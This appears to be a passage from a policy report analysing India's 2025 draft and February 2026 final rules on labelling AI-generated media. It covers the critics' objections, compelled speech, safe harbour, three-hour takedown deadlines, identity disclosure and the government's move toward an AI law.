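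SFLC.in, a legal group that works on digital freedom, preferred a more targeted rule. Its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* cited an Election Commission advisory of 24 October 2025, which required political parties to label synthetic campaign material, keep records of who made it, and take down, within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report, any material that unlawfully misrepresents a person without consent. The advisory applies to identifiable parties and candidates, so it is much easier to enforce than a duty on everyone who posts.

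The argument that the rules duplicate existing law is strong against the clause stating that "information" used for an unlawful act includes SGI, since the government had said that the law did not distinguish SGI from other information. It is weak against the labelling requirement, because the laws that IAMAI listed punish fraud, impersonation and obscenity but do not generally require anyone to disclose that a harmless, realistic video is synthetic. If users have a right to know that, as Krishnan said they do, some new rule is necessary.

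Rediff reported that Krishnan also tried to reassure critics in October that the government would act only against unlawful material, whether or not it was made with AI. The draft did not clearly limit enforcement in this way, since a large platform could risk its safe harbour by knowingly leaving otherwise lawful SGI unlabelled.

### Compelled speech

Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution gives citizens freedom of speech and expression. IFF and IGAP argued that this includes a right not to convey the state's message, which a compulsory label on lawful content could violate. IFF compared the labels to the disclaimers India imposes on films and streaming services.

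The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *Union of India v. Motion Picture Association* (1999), when it upheld rules that made cinemas show educational and news films chosen under a government scheme. Dhruv Garg, a founding partner of IGAP, told Rizwan that under the Court's test, a duty to carry a message can be valid if it helps the public make informed decisions, but may breach Article 19 if it forces someone to carry propaganda or a distorted point of view.

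A small, accurate label would probably survive that test. "AI-generated" is a factual statement about the content, takes no side on any public question, and is meant to inform viewers. The critics have a better case against the draft as MeitY wrote it. A "synthetic" label on a genuine news photograph with corrected lighting would mislead viewers, and it would have to cover a tenth of the picture. A court could reasonably ask why a smaller label would not inform people just as well. Much of the constitutional argument's strength comes from the breadth of the definition and the size of the label, and MeitY could weaken the argument by changing both.

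Krishnan replied in October that the government was not restricting anything: "We are not saying don't put it up". This addresses censorship but not the compelled speech objection, which is about what a creator must add.

### Monitoring and safe harbour

IFF's other legal argument was that rule 4(1A) would push platforms into general monitoring. According to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), IFF said in February 2026 that it had told the ministry in November that such duties were incompatible with section 79 and with the Supreme Court's judgment in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015).

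Under section 79, a platform loses safe harbour if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content and doesn't promptly remove it. In *Shreya Singhal* the Court read this as knowledge from a court order or a government notification. A user's complaint is not enough, so platforms need not judge which of millions of posts are illegal. The draft, by contrast, made large platforms examine content before publication and deemed them at fault if they "failed to act" on unlabelled SGI. In a summary of its submission, the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, warned that this might amount to pre-screening and conflict with the judgment. Makkar went further and questioned whether the government could change the role of intermediaries this much through rules, without amending the Act.

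This is probably the strongest legal objection, though not conclusive. *Shreya Singhal* was about removing unlawful content, and a platform can label a video without deciding whether it is legal. Section 79 also requires due diligence and lets the government prescribe guidelines. The IT Rules already called for proactive detection of material such as child sexual abuse imagery, as CUTS noted, but the draft's explanation extended a platform's responsibility to every piece of SGI that anyone uploaded. A duty to take reasonable steps would be much easier to defend than a duty to ensure that nothing gets through.

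The draft's protection for platforms covered the removal of content, but left unclear whether adding a label would count as modifying content under section 79. A court seems unlikely to punish a platform for adding a label that the rules required, but the ministry could have settled the point in one sentence.

Critics also questioned whether AI generators should count as intermediaries. SFLC.in argued that services such as ChatGPT and Claude create content and so are not intermediaries, which would put them outside the IT Rules unless Parliament amended the Act. IT for Change, a group that works on technology and social justice, warned in its *Submission on the Draft Amendments* (2025) that if the rules treated generators as intermediaries, their providers might claim safe harbour for harmful output merely by labelling it. Both IT for Change and WITNESS wanted a separate AI law that would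 define everyone's duties. Krishnan spoke in January as though the rules plainly covered ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and said that it was not yet time for an AI Act, though India might need one in future.

### Withdraw it, grade it or strengthen it

IFF wanted MeitY to withdraw the draft and write a new framework that respected rights. WITNESS quoted IFF's founder, Apar Gupta, as saying that withdrawal "does not mean abandoning the field". Most other critics wanted to keep some labelling but match it to the level of risk.

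Creators, lawyers, advertisers and platform staff objected to blanket labelling at a closed roundtable on 8 December 2025, after the consultation had ended. Lokmat Times' *Stakeholders flag concerns over blanket labelling in draft IT rules* (2025) is based on a press release from The Dialogue, the New Delhi technology policy think tank that convened the meeting. The creator Tuheena Raj distinguished "AI-authored" from "AI-enhanced" content and said that almost everything in the industry was now enhanced. Raj argued that an AI banner on every video with automatic captions would damage the trust creators depend on, and that strong labels should mainly be for deepfakes and for subjects such as finance, health and politics.

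DSCI proposed more formal tiers. Its high-risk tier included realistic impersonation, election manipulation, simulated financial fraud, intimate images shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material. These would carry stronger duties, such as persistent visible labels. Satire that people might mistake for fact would get a milder contextual label. It is odd to include abuse material in a labelling tier, because platforms should remove it and no label makes it acceptable. Tiers also require platforms to judge what a post means and how dangerous it is, which is often harder than judging whether it is synthetic.

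Whether tiers make sense depends on what labels are for. Labelling harmless content is wasteful if the purpose is to prevent harm, as MeitY's explanatory note suggested. But Krishnan maintained that people have a right to know what is real, and on that view harmlessness is no reason for an exemption. In January he said that a label lets people examine content and know that it "is not masquerading as the truth". That reasoning applies to a realistic video whether it is harmless or fraudulent, but not to a retouched photograph of a real event.

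Some groups supported substantial parts of the draft. CUTS called it timely and backed the clause on unlawful acts, which WITNESS wanted to delete, but asked for graded labels and a review within twelve months. IT for Change considered labels useful but thought the draft required too little of large platforms. The group wanted platforms to slow the spread of harmful synthetic posts, assess how their recommendation systems amplify such posts, publish how long they take to label or remove them, and employ trained moderators who know local languages and contexts.

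## What did the final rules change, and what has happened since?

MeitY accepted the critics' two most common complaints, about routine edits and the ten percent label. But it also added duties and deadlines that were not in the draft, so nobody could comment on them in the consultation. It notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later.

### Draft and final text compared

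The table compares the October draft with the final rules, which MeitY published in the gazette as G.S.R. 120(E). The draft did not change the deadlines in the IT Rules, so the middle column gives the existing limits in those rows.

| | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any information, including text, that reasonably appears authentic or true | Only audio, images and video that appear real and show a person or event as if real |
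| Routine edits | No exemption | Exempt if they do not materially change the meaning |
| Services with a general labelling duty | Those whose tools make or alter SGI | Also those through which users publish, send or share it |
| Visible label | At least 10% of the display | "Easily noticeable and adequately perceivable", no fixed size |
| Audio disclosure | During the first 10% of the duration | At the start, no fixed length |
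| Metadata | An alternative to a label, but the service had to display it | Required as well as a label, where technically feasible |
| Removal of labels | Services may not enable it | Same |
| Large platforms | Ask users to declare SGI, verify, label | Same |
| Knowingly failing to act on SGI that breaks the rules | Platform deemed to have failed in due diligence | Same |
| Unlawful SGI | Existing duties to remove it | Services must also try to prevent it |
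| Identity of offending users | No provision | Possible disclosure to victims |
| Court and government orders | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaints about intimate or impersonating content | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Most other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The gazette text of the 2026 rules sets no minimum percentage for a label's size, although some accounts, such as one by the legal training company LawSikho, say that the label must cover at least 10 percent of the visual surface. Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, considered the ten percent figure unrelated to the rule's purpose and its removal a significant improvement. But the new standard, that a label be "easily noticeable", is vaguer, so a service has to guess how small a label a regulator will accept. The text also still does not specify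 how long a label must stay on screen in a video.

The third row shows a change that attracted less attention. Under the draft, tools labelled what they made and large platforms labelled what people uploaded. The final text extends the general duty to services that merely let users share SGI. According to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), this could bring in messaging apps, listing sites and cloud storage. An end-to-end encrypted messaging service cannot view what its users send, so it is hard to see how it would label a video. The words "to the extent technically feasible" don't obviously help, because they apply to the metadata and not to the visible label.

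### A colour-corrected photo and a cloned voice

The new definition covers only content that appears "real, authentic or true" and depicts a person or event that viewers are likely to take for a real one. The draft covered realistic AI landscapes with no people or events in them, but the new definition probably doesn't. It also excludes all pure text, according to MeitY's FAQs. Gupta (2026), in *Good-faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules*, reported that the ministry issued the FAQs the day after it notified the rules.

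Suppose a photographer brightens a picture of a minister at a rally and corrects its colours. The main definition still covers the photo because it has been altered by computer, looks authentic, and shows a real person, which meets the requirement that the subject be indistinguishable from one. The photo is exempt only if the edit is routine or done in good faith, which can include colour adjustment and noise reduction, and does not "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent" the substance, context or meaning. A copy of the FAQs in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* lists brightness correction, cropping and blurred faces among the edits that do not count.

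The photo needs no label, but the exemption would no longer apply if someone used the same tool to make a wet patch on the road look like blood by shifting the colours, because that changes the photo's meaning. This test is close to the one WITNESS had proposed, and it also meets Krishnan's concern about small edits.

A cloned voice meets both parts of the definition, and the FAQs list voice cloning as an example of SGI. If an audiobook publisher openly uses a clone of an author's voice with permission, the service must put a spoken disclosure at the start and embed metadata. The service must also try to prevent a fraudster from using the same clone to ask the author's mother for money. The rules are less clear about dubbing, such as having a clone of a politician's voice read a Tamil translation of the politician's real speech. They exempt translation only if it does not generate or alter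 "any material part" of the original, and a new voice track arguably does, so a cautious service would label it.

### From labelling to prevention

When Krishnan said in October that the government was asking only for labels, he was describing the draft fairly. The final rules go further. Services must now take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing SGI that breaks any law, and the text lists particular kinds:

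- child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and other obscene or privacy-invading content
- false documents and false electronic records
- material relating to the preparation or procurement of explosives, arms or ammunition
- false depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive

Only SGI outside these categories gets a label. This deals with malicious impersonation better than the draft's labels did, but it demands much more of services, which must judge whether a video is unlawful before anyone complains. In the statement that NewsClick printed, IFF called this an impossible burden given how many laws India has.

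The final rules don't make clear whether a label can keep a fake video from being prohibited as deceptive. They require labels only on content that is not already prohibited, yet whether a fake is "likely to deceive" may depend on whether it is labelled. If deception means making viewers believe the footage is real, a prominent label would usually prevent it. But in the bribery experiments described earlier, viewers who accepted that a video was fake still leaned towards thinking its subject guilty. A court that cared about that effect might treat even a labelled fake as deceptive.

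IFF feared that the clause on false depictions would apply to satire and parody. Nanda said that courts in celebrity deepfake cases usually look for some harm, while this clause requires only a likelihood of deception. An obvious parody should be safe because it deceives nobody, but a dry satirical video that some viewers take literally is at more risk, particularly if the decision is automated.

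The clause on false documents seems to miss some of the documents MeitY clearly meant it to cover. A forged degree certificate without a photograph shows neither a person nor an event, so it does not seem to meet the definition of SGI. Yet the FAQs treat fabricated certificates and official letters as prohibited SGI.

#### Who learns the user's identity?

The most contested addition concerns anonymity. Services covered by rule 3(3) must warn users that making or spreading prohibited SGI may lead to removal of the content, suspension of their account and, "in accordance with applicable law", disclosure of their identity to the victim or someone acting for the victim. IFF read this as mandatory disclosure without judicial oversight, and feared that people would use it to harass dissenters. SFLC.in's *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026) objected that the rules prescribe no procedure.

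IFF somewhat overstates how plain the duty is. The clause tells services what to warn users about, and it refers to other law. Vikaspedia, a government-backed information portal, describes disclosure in its digest of the FAQs as happening where the law requires it and with due process. However, the FAQs are not legally binding, and the next clause, rule 3(1)(cb), makes the position worse. It requires a service that learns of a violation to take "expeditious and appropriate action", including the measures in the warning, but it cross-refers to SGI that needs a label, not to the prohibited kinds. Read literally, the rule means that a service that finds a harmless but unlabelled video should consider suspending the uploader or disclosing their identity.

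This may be a drafting mistake, though the Hindi text has the same cross-reference. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected two passages on the same gazette page that cited India's code of criminal procedure without also citing the criminal code, but it did not change the cross-reference. SFLC.in welcomed the rules for reserving punitive action for unlawful SGI, which MeitY probably intended but did not quite enact.

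#### Safe harbour and the duties on platforms

MeitY restored the assurance that platforms do not lose safe harbour by removing content, which had been missing from the IT Rules since November 2025. The new rule 2(1B) covers any removal that complies with the rules, including removal with automated tools, but does not mention adding a label. Nanda also doubted that a rule could give platforms protection that the Information Technology Act does not, and thought a court might have to decide.

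The critics won fewer concessions on verification. Large platforms still have to check every declaration, and are still treated as having failed due diligence if they knowingly fail to act. Nishith Desai Associates found the threshold for knowledge as unclear as before, and expected cautious platforms to label so much that users stop paying attention to the labels. MeitY also tightened a neighbouring rule. Large platforms must now use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, as well as copies of material they have already removed, whereas previously they only had to "endeavour" to do so.

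It is also still unclear whether the rules apply to AI developers. SFLC.in thought they did by implication, and objected that this stretched the idea of an intermediary. Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* argued instead that the whole burden falls on intermediaries and that developers have no matching duty to embed provenance records. It gave the example of a protest photograph from Tehran that someone had altered with an editing tool. If the tool had recorded the changes, people could still have verified the authentic picture underneath. Without that record, they had to rely on detection, which was then used against the people it should have protected.

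### Three hours to obey an order

The three-hour limit applies when a platform receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer. In the FAQs' example, a platform notified at 11 am of a deceptive synthetic video must disable it by 2 pm. The two-hour limit applies when a person complains about nudity, sexual content or impersonation involving them, even without a court or government order.

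Neither limit applies only to AI content. In ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026), Kahaan Mehta of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, noted that the text does not restrict the three-hour rule to deepfakes. The rule also covers a notice about an ordinary written post that allegedly threatens public order. In the gazette, the two-hour limit is for individuals' complaints, and the old 36-hour limit was already in the IT Rules. IFF's statement instead placed the 36-hour limit in the draft and tied the two-hour limit to orders from the government's Grievance Appellate Committees.

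Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, defended the three-hour deadline in an interview with ThePrint. His main example was Grok, the chatbot built into X, which users had prompted to produce sexualised images of women and minors. If a platform removes such an image after 36 hours, he said, "the damage is done". He also rejected the claim that the deadline was unworkable, saying, "It can be done instantly." He thought platforms had the technical ability because they already take down cricket clips within minutes to protect copyright.

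Singh is probably right that a large platform can physically comply. A government notice has to identify where the content is, so the platform doesn't need to search for it. An industry expert told ThePrint that platforms already meet similar deadlines during elections by clicking the link and taking the post down.

But this doesn't answer the main objection, that the deadlines leave too little time to review orders. Copyright systems compare an upload with a reference copy supplied by the owner, whereas a takedown order can require someone to decide whether criticism of a minister threatens public order. T.V. Ramachandran of the Broadband India Forum, whose patron members include Meta and Google, said that two or three hours may be too short because each request goes through several internal checks and needs approval from different teams. Those checks allow a platform to notice a bad order.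 Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a non-profit, expected platforms to comply at once even in contested cases. IFF warned that the deadlines would "eliminate any meaningful human review".

Singh's example supports the two-hour limit better than the three-hour one. A woman who finds a fabricated nude of herself gains a lot from having it removed 22 hours sooner, and a platform can usually tell quickly that the image is intimate. Impersonation is harder to judge. A politician filmed taking a bribe could complain that the genuine video is a deepfake, and the platform would have two hours to assess the claim with the unreliable detectors described earlier, so removing the video would be the safe choice.

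Industry representatives suggested a compromise they called "stop the clock". A platform would restrict the content at once, then have longer to review it and hear from the authorities. This would stop the spread that worried Singh and still allow mistakes to be corrected. A lawful post would still be restricted for a time, but that seems better than removing it permanently without review.

The Grok episode also suggests how much pressure the government could apply under the old deadlines. In early January 2026, the government sent X a notice that threatened its safe harbour and demanded a compliance report within 72 hours. X acknowledged lapses in moderation, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. This happened before the new rules existed, so it is evidence that threatening safe harbour works, but not that three hours is the right limit or that platforms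 can label accurately.

### More amendments, and what courts might do

Less than six weeks after the final rules took effect, the ministry (MeitY) published another draft, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Second Amendment Rules* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) dates it to 30 March. The government called the changes "clarificatory and procedural", but GNI, a coalition that works on freedom of expression and privacy in technology, considered them substantive and feared they would bring more censorship, weaker privacy and less due process.

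The government also added to the officials who can send notices that trigger the three-hour deadline. In a notification dated 19 May 2026, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised an officer to send notices under rule 3(1)(d). The February rules had already clarified that a police administration could have more than one authorised officer. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) connected the takedown power with Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal through which many agencies and state governments can send notices, with little transparency and few safeguards. The quality of these notices matters more when the deadline is shorter, because platforms have less time to question them.

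Both sides can cite court decisions on the IT Rules. Human Rights Watch noted that the Supreme Court stayed the creation of a government fact-checking unit in March 2024, and that courts had also stayed parts of the rules that imposed a code of ethics and a complaints system on digital news media. The Madras High Court feared that government oversight could rob the media of its independence. But before the February rules came in, the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to government takedown notices. According to SabrangIndia, X had argued that the notices were poorly reasoned and did not follow proper procedure.

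A challenge to the labelling duty alone would be harder now that MeitY has dropped the ten percent rule and exempted routine edits. The duty to prevent unlawful SGI looks more open to challenge, because it requires services to decide what is illegal without an order. The three-hour limit falls between the two. It starts with an order, as the Supreme Court required in *Shreya Singhal*, but leaves very little time to contest that order.

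### From "no law needed" to a promised law

On 19 December 2025, the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. It reasoned that existing laws, including the Information Technology Act, and industry regulators could handle many of the risks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The February rules fit that position because they extended an existing framework to synthetic content.

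Vaishnaw had moved away from his earlier position by October 2026. On 8 October he said he would ask his department for a consultation paper on AI regulation, focused on safety. The paper would come within a month and focus heavily on deepfakes, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He called deepfakes a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society. He said that people "believe them" and get lured into "doing wrong things and believing wrong things", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He again wanted technical tools as well as legislation, with industry taking the main responsibility.

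On 23 October, at an NDTV summit, he went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. He also wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses, and urged the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had changed the government's mind. He promised the paper in the "coming weeks" but gave no date.

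Parliament could pass a law that, unlike rules, directly requires AI developers to mark what their systems produce, whether or not they count as intermediaries. The law could also turn the consent principle Vaishnaw put forward in February into an enforceable right. The February rules mention consent only for intimate images, and prohibit other false depictions on the grounds that they deceive.

The month Vaishnaw had allowed ended on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the consultation paper had still not appeared. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of international concern about AI and encryption.
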